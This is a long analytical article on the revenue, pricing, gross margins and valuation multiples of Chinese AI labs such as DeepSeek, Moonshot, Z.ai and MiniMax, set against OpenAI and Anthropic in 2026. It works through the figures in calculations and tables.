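On November 12th ByteDance's workplace assistant, Doubao Work, added Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models to its menu, each with a rate showing how quickly it uses up a customer's allowance. The rate is 0.65 for ByteDance's own Doubao 2.1 Pro and 0.01 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 凤凰网's view, this makes the models consumables. DeepSeek is trying to earn money from the software around its models, such as Harness, which had 1.54 million daily users in early November. The company was also preparing a marketplace for plug-ins. Rivals can't copy the marketplace or its users, though they can copy DeepSeek's weights in an afternoon.

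### Whether openness was worth it

The case against open weights is that other companies can host a lab's model and sell it in competition with the lab, which can't withdraw the weights once they are released. Huxiu contrasts this with how software companies used to expand abroad, by finding customers, signing contracts and collecting subscriptions, so that use and revenue grew together. In August an investor driving south from San Francisco airport saw a Moonshot billboard for Kimi among advertisements for American coding agents. An engineer who tries Kimi after seeing the billboard may pay Moonshot, pay a cloud company that hosts the model, or use it without paying anyone.

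The case for open weights is that most of these users would never have become customers of a closed Chinese model. ChinaTalk says an open model creates buzz more easily than "a closed one no-one wants to pay for". An American company may well refuse to send its code to a server in Beijing, but it can run Chinese weights on its own machines or buy access from an American host. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares the strategy to the early consumer internet, when Google gave away email, Facebook gave away a social network, and both made money from users' attention.

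Google gives Android away and earns money from search and its app store. This comparison fits Alibaba, which has a cloud business, better than it fits the labs. Moonshot has neither a cloud business nor a search engine, so it gains mostly reputation from releasing its weights, and it then has to turn that reputation into sales.

A lab that keeps 22 percent of a model's tokens, as Z.ai did, earns more by opening the weights only if total use is at least four and a half times what it would have been with closed weights. A lab that keeps 8 percent of spending, as DeepSeek does on OpenRouter, needs twelve and a half times as much use. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter has grown by much more than that since late 2024, but they were also much cheaper than their rivals and became much better over the same period, so openness may not explain the growth. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages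 open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes one software executive who says open-weight use has surged because flagship models are "too expensive", and another who compares using flagship models for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. Both are arguments for a cheap model, open or closed. GPT-5.6 Luna's success after its price cut suggests that OpenAI doesn't need open weights to win such customers, though its fame may have helped.

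Because chips are scarce, developers lose less revenue to the companies that host their models than it seems. Moonshot, for example, turned away new subscribers in July. When another company runs K3 for a customer Moonshot would have turned away, Moonshot loses no sale and may earn something under the new licence.

Releasing open weights was probably worth the lost revenue while these labs were unknown, but it has become less worthwhile now that customers want the models for their own sake. The labs seem to agree. Moonshot and Z.ai attached conditions to their best models within three weeks of each other, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their strongest models closed because they need the money.

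However, open weights can't explain most of the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, because customers pay so little for Chinese models, whoever collects the money. If the companies that made Chinese open models received all $4.0 billion spent on them, and none of it were already in Rhodium's total, the Chinese share would rise to only 14 percent. Closed models might have sold at higher prices, but to fewer people.

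## Prices, paying customers and gross margins

With open weights or closed, a developer's revenue is the product of two numbers:

revenue = price × quantity that customers pay for

Chinese developers charge much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of their users pay nothing. The developers also keep less of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. People at Chinese labs think about their business in these terms too, according to *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, an aiproem newsletter article based on conversations with lab staff and investors.

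### The price of a task

Most leading Chinese models cost about $0.04 to $0.50 per standard task, even after price rises in 2026, according to Rhodium figures reported by iFeng. The most expensive GPT models cost about $1 to $2 per task, and the top Claude models cost about $2 to $4.

Rhodium probably took these figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models and began publishing a cost per task in June. The firm runs each model through its Intelligence Index, a large set of tests, and divides the total bill by the number of tasks. DoiT, which helps businesses manage cloud spending, quotes the results for three American models: $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. All three fall within Rhodium's ranges. A recent version of the index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category, mostly in English text, according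 to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These tasks are much harder than ordinary chat questions and cost far more.

If a Chinese model costs $0.25 per task and a Claude model costs $3, Anthropic has to sell 1 million tasks to bring in $3 million, and the Chinese developer has to sell 12 million. Across Rhodium's ranges, a Chinese developer has to sell 4 to 100 tasks to match the revenue from one Claude task.

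The bank UBS estimates that Chinese API prices are often 10 to 20 percent of foreign ones, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). If that held for everything the companies sell, it would be possible to work out the quantity from Rhodium's ratio of revenues:

10.2% ÷ 20% = 51%

10.2% ÷ 10% = 102%

The seven Chinese developers would then be selling at least half as much paid work as OpenAI and Anthropic, and possibly about the same amount. Low prices could therefore account for most or all of the revenue gap. Chinese developers might not close the gap by charging American prices, though, because many of their customers came for the low ones.

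The price gap also depends on which models are compared. According to aiproem, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was about 70 percent cheaper for output and about 50 percent cheaper for input in spring 2026 than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Claude model. If all Chinese prices were 30 to 50 percent of American ones, a tenth of the revenue would mean that Chinese developers sell only a fifth to a third as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

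Prices per token can also be misleading about the cost of a task. Anthropic advertised Opus 5 as half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), but it costs only 26 percent less per task. Opus 5 must use about one and a half times as many tokens per task, or a more expensive mix of them. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that token prices are almost useless for predicting the cost of a task when an agent does the work, because agents keep rereading text and retrying after failures.

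Agents do make customers care more about price. A chatbot uses about 30,000 tokens to summarize *Hamlet*, while an agent can use up to 20 million on a basic coding task, according to DigitalToday. At GPT-5.5's input price of $5.00 per million tokens, that is 15 cents for *Hamlet* and up to $100 for the coding. At the $0.15 that Fortune gives for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, it is half a cent and $3. (Discounts for text that a model has already processed would lower all of these bills, especially for coding.)

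Customers also have to pay for failures. DoiT proposes a simple correction:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose the $0.25 model succeeds half the time and the $3 model 80 percent of the time. A solved task then costs $0.50 with the first and $3.75 with the second. But if someone has to spend $10 worth of time finding and repairing each failure, the totals become $10.50 and $6.25, so the $3 model is cheaper overall. These success rates are hypothetical, but they illustrate how Anthropic can charge ten times as much and still find customers. The example also fits UBS's observation that companies are starting to use expensive models for complex work and cheap ones for large volumes of repetitive work.

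### Users who pay

Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's assistant Tongyi about 170 million and DeepSeek about 130 million, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile cited in 张. Most of these users pay nothing.

MiniMax has published the clearest figures on paying users. In the first nine months of 2025, its apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million, or 6.4 percent, paid. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025. MiniMax was therefore at least as good as OpenAI at persuading people to pay, and probably a little better, since counting ChatGPT's users by the month would raise their number and lower the share who pay.

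MiniMax's customers pay much less, though. A standard plan for Hailuo, its video generator, costs as little as 55 yuan, or about $8, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. The average paying user seems to spend even less than the Hailuo price suggests. Consumer apps supplied 71 percent of MiniMax's revenue around the time of its listing, including about 21 percentage points from Talkie's advertisements. If those shares held for all of 2025, when revenue was $79 million, paying users spent about $40 million, or $22 each for the year, which is roughly the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus.

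MiniMax may also not be representative of apps inside China, because successful Chinese apps tend to earn their money abroad. Of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI apps in a 2025 ranking, 19 made most of their revenue abroad, according to ForkLog. *The realities of AI start-ups in 2025*, a translated Chinese article, reports that Kling earned over 70 percent of its revenue overseas and that Chinese consumers commonly expect software to be free. One developer it quotes says launching a product in China is a way to lose money.

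Competition keeps consumer prices near zero. In *Part II* of a series on Chinese models as a business, aiproem attributes the low prices to price wars and to big platforms that subsidize AI and bundle it with other services. If ByteDance charged for Doubao, users could move to a free assistant from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Charging could bring in considerable income, but Chinese developers would still earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. If 5 percent of Doubao's monthly users paid 55 yuan a month, ByteDance would earn an extra $1.9 billion a year, and Chinese developers' revenue would rise from 10.2 percent to 12.0 percent of the two American companies' revenue.

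Morgan Stanley is more optimistic about the long run and expects consumer AI in China to generate up to 294 billion yuan ($44 billion) in revenue by 2030, iFeng reports. At 55 yuan a month, that would take 445 million subscribers, more than Doubao's entire audience. The forecast makes sense only if advertising, shopping commissions or much higher prices provide much of the revenue.

### Business customers

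Chinese businesses spend less on software than American ones, partly out of habit. Bamboo Works points out that companies in China often get a model as part of their cloud service, so most of the money goes to computing. Buyers also have good reason to refuse high prices when model weights are free and platforms are subsidized. Lower wages probably matter too, because they reduce the value of a tool that saves labor.

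State-owned companies, banks and government agencies, which paid Z.ai to install models on their own machines, have been the main exception.

Z.ai probably retreated less from custom installations than the fall in their share of its revenue, from 73.7 percent to 13.5 percent, suggests. China Innovation Watch puts cloud API revenue for the first half of 2025 at 29 million yuan, or 15.2 percent of the total, which leaves about 162 million yuan ($23 million) for installations. The ARR figures for January, March and August imply that Z.ai's platform earned around $175 million in the first half of 2026. If that was the other 86.5 percent of revenue, installations brought in about $27 million. This rough estimate suggests that revenue from custom work held steady while the rest of Z.ai's revenue grew.

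### Gross margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers:

gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) ÷ revenue

If customers pay $100 for a model's answers, and the chips, electricity and hosting behind those answers cost $35, the gross margin is 65 percent. Researchers' salaries and the cost of training the next model come out of the remaining $65.

The table combines Rhodium's estimates, from iFeng and Huxiu, with the figures that 张 takes from Epoch AI's study:

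| Developer | Part of the business | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole company | 2026 | About 65% |
| Anthropic | API | 2026 | Over 80% |
| DeepSeek | Whole company | July 2026 | About 45% |
| DeepSeek | API | July 2026 | About 83% (Rhodium) |
| DeepSeek | API for V4 models | 2026 | 70–80% (Epoch AI) |
| Z.ai | Whole company | First half of 2026 | About 26% |
| Z.ai | API | First half of 2026 | 24.6% |
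| MiniMax | Whole company | First half of 2026 | 17.9% |
| MiniMax | Developers and businesses | January–September 2025 | 69.4% |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps | January–September 2025 | 4.7% |

DeepSeek's API margin is about as high as Anthropic's, although its prices are among the lowest anywhere. The gap between 83 percent and 70 to 80 percent isn't important, since both are estimates for a private company and may cover different models. DeepSeek's own disclosure from early 2025 implies a gross margin of 84.5 percent. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that answering a day's requests cost $87,072 and would have earned $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged for all of them.

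But DeepSeek didn't charge for all of them. Its website and app were free, so its actual revenue was substantially lower. Free use probably also accounts for most of the difference between its API margin and its company margin in 2026. If the API brings in all of DeepSeek's revenue, then for every $100 of revenue the company spends $17 on serving paying customers and $55 on serving everyone, so $38 goes on people who paid nothing. OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale, and 张 reports that it spends $3.9 billion a year on answers for non-paying users, or a little under $5 per user.

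MiniMax's margin on sales to developers and businesses probably fell sharply as API sales grew. That margin was 69.4 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, these sales supplied 63.4 percent of revenue, and the company's overall margin was 17.9 percent. If the business margin had stayed at 69.4 percent, MiniMax would have had to lose 71 cents on every dollar of app revenue. If the apps still had a margin of 4.7 percent, the business margin was about 25 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's API margin.

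Z.ai's overall margin fell even though its API business was becoming more profitable. It was 56.3 percent in 2024 and 41.0 percent in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), and about 26 percent in the first half of 2026. In 2025, installations had a margin of 48.8 percent and the API only 18.9 percent. If both margins had stayed the same in 2026, the shift towards the API would have lowered the overall margin to about 23 percent. The shift therefore accounts for all of the fall after 2025, and a better API margin offset a little of it. Z.ai was moving away from installations, which were hard to expand, and towards an API business that was growing by about half every month.

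UBS argues that Chinese prices are low because of efficiency, not subsidies, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each request. UBS estimates that some Chinese models use up to about 10 percent of their parameters at a time, while some American ones use 15 to 30 percent, according to TechNode. The best Chinese providers also keep their chips busy more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 50 percent for the industry. UBS puts most Chinese API margins at 20 to 40 percent.

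These estimates roughly fit together. Take 10 percent of parameters against 20 percent, chips that are busy 70 percent of the time against 45 percent, and a gross margin of 30 percent against Anthropic's 65 percent:

10/20 × 45/70 × 35/70 = 0.16

The Chinese price would be 16 percent of the American one, in the middle of UBS's range. The two technical savings leave about a third of the original cost, and the thinner margin then halves the price. This assumes that the models are the same size and the chips equally expensive. Chinese models are often smaller, which would lower the price further, but scarce chips could raise it. Efficiency therefore lowers the price more than thin margins do, but UBS doesn't account for how much more of the saving a company with Anthropic's pricing power would keep.

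As a result, the gap in gross profit is wider than the gap in revenue. Anthropic's ARR of $65 billion is 22 times the combined $2.9 billion of DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. At the margins in the table, Anthropic's gross profit is about $42 billion, which is 54 times the three companies' combined gross profit of about $0.8 billion.

Agents could reduce margins further where customers pay a fixed monthly fee. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Wire China that agents can raise the computing cost of each user by 10 to 100 times. A $20 subscription that costs $2 to serve has a margin of 90 percent. If the subscriber starts using agents and the cost rises tenfold, the margin falls to zero. Developers can limit use or charge by the token, but customers charged by the token have to accept a less predictable bill.

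### Profitable tokens and unprofitable companies

MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026 and kept $20.8 million of it after the cost of serving customers. It spent $296.9 million on research and development in the same period, two and a half times its revenue. Much of the growth in research spending came from renting cloud computing to train models. Its adjusted net loss was $293 million, Huxiu reports.

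The price of an API request has to cover the computing for that request, but not the training of the next model, which costs the same whether the current one has a thousand customers or a million. MiniMax's gross profit paid for only 7 percent of its research. At the same margin, it would need about $1.66 billion of revenue every six months to pay for all of it, 14 times what it earned. At Anthropic's margin, it would need $457 million, about four times what it earned.

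Software companies can usually sell the same basic product for years to earn back what they spent developing it, but an AI model may lead its rivals for only a few months. A model that cost $300 million to develop and made a gross profit of $40 million a month would pay for itself in seven and a half months. If a competitor made it obsolete after six, the developer would lose $60 million even though it made money on every token. Huxiu points out that success can make the problem worse in the short run, because more customers need more chips and a high ranking makes it harder to skip the next round of training.

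American labs have had the same problem. Epoch AI found in *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent two to three times their revenue. Computing cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. According to reporting that Epoch AI used, Anthropic earned about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on serving customers, which left a gross margin of only 40 percent. It spent about another $4.1 billion on training.

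Anthropic's revenue has since grown faster than its computing costs. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17.0 billion. Computing fell from about one and a half times revenue to less than 60 percent of it, although Anthropic was spending far more in dollars. This is encouraging for the Chinese labs because it shows that a lab with heavy losses and a middling margin can improve both quickly. But MiniMax and Z.ai would have to do so while charging much lower prices than Anthropic.

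### Price changes in 2026

Chinese labs raised prices in early 2026. Z.ai's service broke down in February under demand for its GLM-5 model, and the company apologized and raised its prices. Its shares then fell 22 percent in a day, erasing more than $10 billion of market value, according to DigitalToday.

Z.ai and its rivals could charge more because demand exceeded what their chips could serve. aiproem reports that labs began to favour customers who paid full price or signed up for several years. One insider compared this to giving up cheap grain spirit to sell Moutai, the liquor served at Chinese state banquets. The insider was content to lose some customers.

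The 2026 price rises had a modest effect on profits at first. Z.ai's API margin was −0.4 percent in the first half of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. The full-year margin was 18.9 percent, so the second-half margin must have been about 22 percent. It rose only to 24.6 percent in the first half of 2026. Most of the improvement therefore came before the price rises, and higher computing costs may have absorbed much of the extra income.

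American prices were still rising in July, The Decoder reported. At the end of the month, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and the API price of Terra by 20 percent. A week later it made Luna the default in the free version of ChatGPT, with unlimited text chats, and in August it temporarily cut prices for Sol by more than 20 percent, according to Huxiu. Anthropic launched Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5. Ars Technica links these moves to customers leaving for cheaper Chinese models.

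Prices have converged most among the cheapest models. Luna's output cost $6.00 per million tokens in mid-July, according to PitchBook, so the cut took it to $1.20. GLM-5.3-Flash launched in August at $0.50, so the cut brought Luna from twelve times GLM's price to 2.4 times. Prices for the top models moved less. In September, Rhodium still put the best Claude models at $2 to $4 per task, several times the price of most Chinese models.

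aiproem argues that Chinese open models will limit what anyone can charge, because at least one lab will always have a reason to publish a strong model and deprive its rivals of profit. That is convincing for routine work, where customers can switch easily. It is less convincing for the most capable models, since Anthropic was able to keep charging high prices while its revenue grew several-fold.

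If the seven Chinese developers raised prices again, by 50 percent, and sold the same amount of work, their combined ARR would rise from $10.7 billion to $16.1 billion and their share from 10.2 percent to 15.3 percent. If they lost a fifth of their sales as a result, their share would be only 12.2 percent. OpenAI's price cuts make such losses more likely. At peak hours, output from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash already costs $1.20 per million tokens, the same as output from OpenAI's Luna after the cut.

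## What investors pay for a dollar of revenue

Chinese developers charge their customers much less than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but investors pay more for each dollar those customers bring in. The usual measure is the valuation multiple:

valuation multiple = valuation of the company ÷ ARR

An investor who buys into a company at a multiple of 50 pays $50 for every dollar of its annualized revenue. Investors normally compare a mature company's price with its profit, but most AI labs have no profit.

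iFeng gives Rhodium's multiples for five companies. Dividing a multiple by the company's gross margin gives the price of a dollar of gross profit:

| Company | Multiple of ARR | Gross margin | Multiple of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 163 | 45% | 362 |
| Moonshot | 50 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 46 | 26% | 177 |
| OpenAI | 34 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 21 | 65% | 32 |

Investors pay about twice as much for a dollar of Z.ai's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's, but more than five times as much for a dollar of Z.ai's gross profit as for a dollar of Anthropic's.

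A multiple like this would make no sense for ByteDance, Alibaba or Kuaishou, whose value comes mostly from shops, advertising and video. Not all Chinese technology companies are highly priced, either. Chinese cloud providers trade at lower multiples than American ones, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's (cited in Caixin Global, 2026).

### Checking the American multiples

Rhodium's multiples for OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit the revenue figures in its own comparison:

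34 × $40 billion = $1.36 trillion

21 × $65 billion = $1.37 trillion

Neither company had raised money at close to that price. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March round and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, when it nearly became the first private company worth $1 trillion. Dividing those valuations by $40 billion and $65 billion gives multiples of 21 and 15.

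Rhodium probably used older revenue figures. In a June table, China AI Map divides OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by an ARR of $25 billion to get 34, and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by $47 billion to get 20.5. Rounded, both match Rhodium's multiples, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This can't be confirmed, because press accounts of Rhodium's report don't give the valuations or dates behind the American multiples.

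Pairing a price with the revenue of about the same date is a sensible method. It does mean that Rhodium compared American prices from the spring with Chinese prices from August, and these multiples change quickly:

| Company | Valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2026 | $840 billion | $20 billion | 42 |
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| OpenAI, August | $852 billion | $40 billion | 21 |
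| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, May price and July revenue | $965 billion | $65 billion | 15 |
| Anthropic, hoped-for listing price and July revenue | $2 trillion | $65 billion | 31 |

The first row comes from PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026), and Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* gives Anthropic's February valuation.

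OpenAI's August multiple is based on a share sale. Smalera (2026) reports that the company's current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares on 10 August at the March valuation. Moonshot's multiple of 50 was therefore about 2.4 times OpenAI's that month, rather than the one and a half times that Rhodium's figures suggest. But OpenAI bought the shares itself, so the sale is weak evidence of what outsiders would have paid.

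More than half of the gap between OpenAI's multiple of 34 and Anthropic's 21 comes from differences in how the two companies count revenue. China AI Map puts OpenAI's spring ARR at about $33 billion when counted on a gross basis, as Anthropic's is, which would lower OpenAI's multiple to 26.

### DeepSeek's 163

The Chinese multiples are easier to reproduce. Moonshot's is its $50 billion valuation divided by $1 billion in revenue. DeepSeek's is $74 billion divided by about $454 million, but both numbers are doubtful.

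The $74 billion was the valuation at which DeepSeek was seeking new money, Fortune reported on 27 August. Its last completed round, in June, valued it at $52 billion, according to Augment's *DeepSeek's $52B valuation, found in a filing*. Forkast, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote in September that the company's formal fundraising had stalled in midsummer, while trades in existing shares implied a valuation of about $71 billion.

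The revenue figure matters even more. If DeepSeek's ARR is $1 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, the multiple falls by more than half:

| Valuation | ARR of $454 million | ARR of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $52 billion (June round) | 115 | 52 |
| $71 billion (trades in existing shares) | 156 | 71 |
| $74 billion (asking price) | 163 | 74 |

Rhodium's most striking multiple is therefore its least reliable one. At the lowest combination in the table, DeepSeek looks much like Moonshot.

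The general finding that investors pay more for a dollar of revenue at Chinese labs is better supported. The four Chinese labs are worth about $200 billion together. DeepSeek is valued at $74 billion and Moonshot at $50 billion, while the stock market valued Z.ai at about $66 billion in early September and MiniMax at just under $10 billion in July. The total is 11 percent of the $1.8 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic, or 10 percent with DeepSeek at its June valuation, but the four labs earn 3.7 percent as much as the two American companies.

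### What a high multiple can mean

The most respectable reason for paying a high multiple is expected growth. If Moonshot's valuation stayed at $50 billion, its multiple would fall from 50 to 21 once its revenue had grown by a factor of:

50 ÷ 21 = 2.4

Growth of 7.5 percent a month would do that in a year. The time needed for other multiples and growth rates is:

| Starting multiple | Revenue must grow | At 5% a month | At 10% a month | At 20% a month |
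|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 (Z.ai) | 2.2 times | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 50 (Moonshot) | 2.4 times | 18 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 74 (DeepSeek, ARR of $1 billion) | 3.5 times | 26 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 163 (DeepSeek, Rhodium's figure) | 7.8 times | 42 months | 22 months | 11 months |

Chinese labs were growing faster than any of these rates in the summer of 2026. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's ARR was $300 million in June. If it reached $1 billion in August, it more than tripled in two months.

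However, the table understates the growth investors need, because it keeps Moonshot's valuation at $50 billion. For someone who bought at that valuation to earn 20 percent over the year, Moonshot's revenue would have to grow 2.9 times, rather than the 2.4 times in the table, by the time its multiple reached 21. Anthropic's revenue will be growing too, so its multiple will also fall if its valuation stays constant.

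Scarcity may also raise share prices. A Caixin cover story from May, which Global Neighbours reposted, cites a UBS analyst who thinks Z.ai and MiniMax benefit because few developers of general-purpose models are publicly listed anywhere in the world. A fund manager who wants to own such a company but can't get into a private round has few to choose from. Both companies traded at more than 100 times ARR at the time.

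MiniMax's later share price counts against this as a full explanation. On 17 July the company was worth HK$75.4 billion, or about $9.6 billion, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). That is only 12 times its estimated August ARR of $800 million, and lower than any multiple in Rhodium's list. MiniMax shares are as scarce as Z.ai's, so investors must have seen some other difference between the two companies. (With MiniMax's half-year revenue, doubled, the multiple would be 41.)

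A multiple can also be high because the revenue is small. Another $500 million of ARR would cut DeepSeek's multiple from 163 to 78, but Anthropic's only from 20.5 to 20.3. DeepSeek has put little effort into earning money. It uses more than 70 percent of its computing for training rather than for answering customers, 张 reports, and its founder's hedge fund could pay for years of research, according to Fortune (2026). Investors may be paying for its researchers, its reputation or its importance to the Chinese state. Forkast favours the last explanation. If that is right, the multiple is not very informative, although the investors could still be paying too much.

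### Private rounds and market prices

The multiples also mix two kinds of price. In a private funding round, a company and a few investors negotiate a price for some new shares, and the headline valuation applies that price to every share. In June, for example, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion at a $52 billion valuation, so the price investors paid for about 14 percent of the company was used to value all of it. New investors in private companies also often get special rights, such as being repaid first if the company does badly, which make their shares worth more than employees' shares.

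Insiders can influence the price too. The newsletter genaiassembling reported in *How to Value DeepSeek* that DeepSeek's founder might supply about 40 percent of the money for that round himself. DeepSeek's business can't have changed enough in a month to explain the rise in its reported valuation, from about $10 billion in early April to more than $20 billion on 22 April and $45 billion on 6 May.

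A private valuation then stays put until the next deal. Moonshot's went up in large steps:

| Date | Moonshot's valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $3.3 billion | – | – |
| End of 2025 | About $4 billion | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | About $20 billion | Over $200 million | About 100 |
| July 2026 | Over $30 billion | $300 million | About 100 |
| August 2026 | $50 billion | $1 billion | 50 |

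Huxiu says Moonshot's valuation rose much faster than its revenue after the end of 2025. That is true if its ARR was already well above $80 million then, which seems likely. But most of that difference arose before the summer. Between July and August the valuation rose by about two thirds while the revenue multiple halved.

Valuations have risen this steeply outside China too. Moonshot's rose 15-fold from February 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic's rose 16-fold from February 2025 to May 2026, starting from the $60 billion given in CB Insights' *Gas pedal* (2025).

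Shares on a stock exchange get a new price every few seconds, from many buyers and sellers who can see the company's accounts. The resulting market value also applies the latest price to every share, but outsiders can at least see when opinion changes. Opinion about Z.ai and MiniMax changed violently:

| Date in 2026 | Z.ai (HK$ billion) | MiniMax (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak before 5 June | About 900 | About 400 or more |
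| 5 June | Just under 600 | Just under 200 |
| 16 July | 721 | 89 |
| 17 July | 515 | 75 |

Bianews' *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元* (2026) gives the June values and the falls used to calculate the peaks. On 17 July alone, Z.ai lost HK$205 billion (about $26 billion) in market value, 16 times its August ARR. TechWeb connected the falls with news about Moonshot, which unveiled Kimi K3 that month.

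Even after that fall, Z.ai's shares cost HK$1,107, nine and a half times the January offer price of HK$116.20, according to China Innovation Watch. The ARR of Z.ai's platform rose 22-fold between January and August, so revenue growth could explain the whole rise in the share price.

Rhodium's multiple of 46 implies that Z.ai, with an ARR of $1.6 billion, is worth about $74 billion. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put Z.ai's market value at $66 billion in early September, which would make the multiple 41. Rhodium may have used a share price from a few weeks earlier.

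### Whether the prices are too high

ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that money is reaching Chinese AI companies faster than they can absorb it, partly because government funds are directing capital into the industry. Caixin Global (2026) reports that some companies were running several funding rounds at once.

Investors at a forum covered by Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* played down the danger. They said they still looked for a technical lead, a business that could grow and a way to sell their shares eventually. But one of them, Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital, said terms used to be fairly easy to negotiate and the balance of power had since shifted. That is worrying, because investors who can't bargain over terms probably can't negotiate a lower price.

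Moonshot and the American hosting company Fireworks each have an ARR of about $1 billion. Augment reports that Fireworks raised money at a $17.5 billion valuation and that its revenue had grown about fivefold in a year. Investors pay nearly three times as much for a dollar of Moonshot's revenue, even though Moonshot, unlike Fireworks, has to pay to train its models. Moonshot could justify the difference if it gets hosts to share their revenue, or if its next models win customers that Fireworks can't reach.

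According to Huxiu, all the high Chinese multiples reflect a bet that money now going to cloud companies and application makers will later reach the labs. Huxiu compares the labs with Amazon and Uber, which lost money for years while they grew, but warns that funding from investors can't replace revenue from customers forever.

Z.ai provides the best evidence that high multiples can be reasonable. On 9 June the company was worth $64.9 billion, which China AI Map put at 130 to 216 times its estimated ARR. By early September the multiple had fallen to about 41 because revenue had grown while the company's value had barely changed. An investor who bought on 9 June had therefore made almost nothing.

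American investors accept high multiples too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* notes that the software company Palantir and the cloud provider Nebius have traded at roughly 55 times revenue. It also quotes an investor who thought that 30 times revenue, or $3 trillion, would be a very low price for Anthropic. That figure assumes revenue of $100 billion, which Anthropic's backers expected only by the end of 2026. $3 trillion would be 46 times July's ARR, the same multiple as Rhodium's for Z.ai. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, argues that Anthropic, which has barely made any profit, would need profits on Amazon's scale to justify even $2 trillion.

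Profits give a rough way to test all of these prices. Suppose growth eventually slows, investors pay 25 times annual profit, and a lab keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit. Each company would then need this much revenue to be worth its present price:

| Company | Valuation | Revenue needed | Compared with its ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $170 billion | 4 times |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $193 billion | 3 times |
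| Anthropic | $2 trillion | $400 billion | 6 times |
| Moonshot | $50 billion | $10 billion | 10 times |
| Z.ai | $66 billion | $13 billion | 8 times |
| DeepSeek | $74 billion | $15 billion | 15 to 33 times |
| MiniMax | $9.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 2.4 times |

The assumptions are generous to the Chinese labs. A company with a gross margin of 26 percent that kept 20 percent of its revenue as profit would have only 6 percent left for research and other operating expenses. Z.ai's gross margin would have to rise a great deal, as Anthropic's did, before it could keep that much profit and still fund its research.

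To justify their valuations, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would together need about $38 billion a year in revenue, three and a half times what all seven Chinese developers earned in the summer of 2026. One of them could well earn its share, but it seems much less likely that all three will while they undercut each other, so the group looks overpriced even if no single company clearly is. MiniMax is the exception, because at its July price it would need less growth than OpenAI.

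### Share prices and listings since September

Z.ai and MiniMax shares fell sharply several times in autumn 2026. Both were down more than 7 percent during trading on 15 September (Eastmoney, *港股大模型“双雄”齐跳水，智谱、MINIMAX均跌超7%*, 2026). On 20 October, Z.ai fell below HK$500 (Eastmoney, *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%*, 2026). On 11 November, Z.ai rose more than 8 percent in early trading, then fell to more than 5 percent below the previous day's price, and MiniMax reversed similarly (Eastmoney, *港股“大模型双雄”跳水，盘中均跌超5%*, 2026).

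HK$500 is less than half of Z.ai's share price on 17 July. If the drop wasn't even partly due to a share split, the company was worth roughly $30 billion in October, not counting any shares it had issued since July. That would be 17 to 19 times its late-summer ARR, less than Rhodium's multiple for Anthropic, and Z.ai's revenue would no longer carry a premium.

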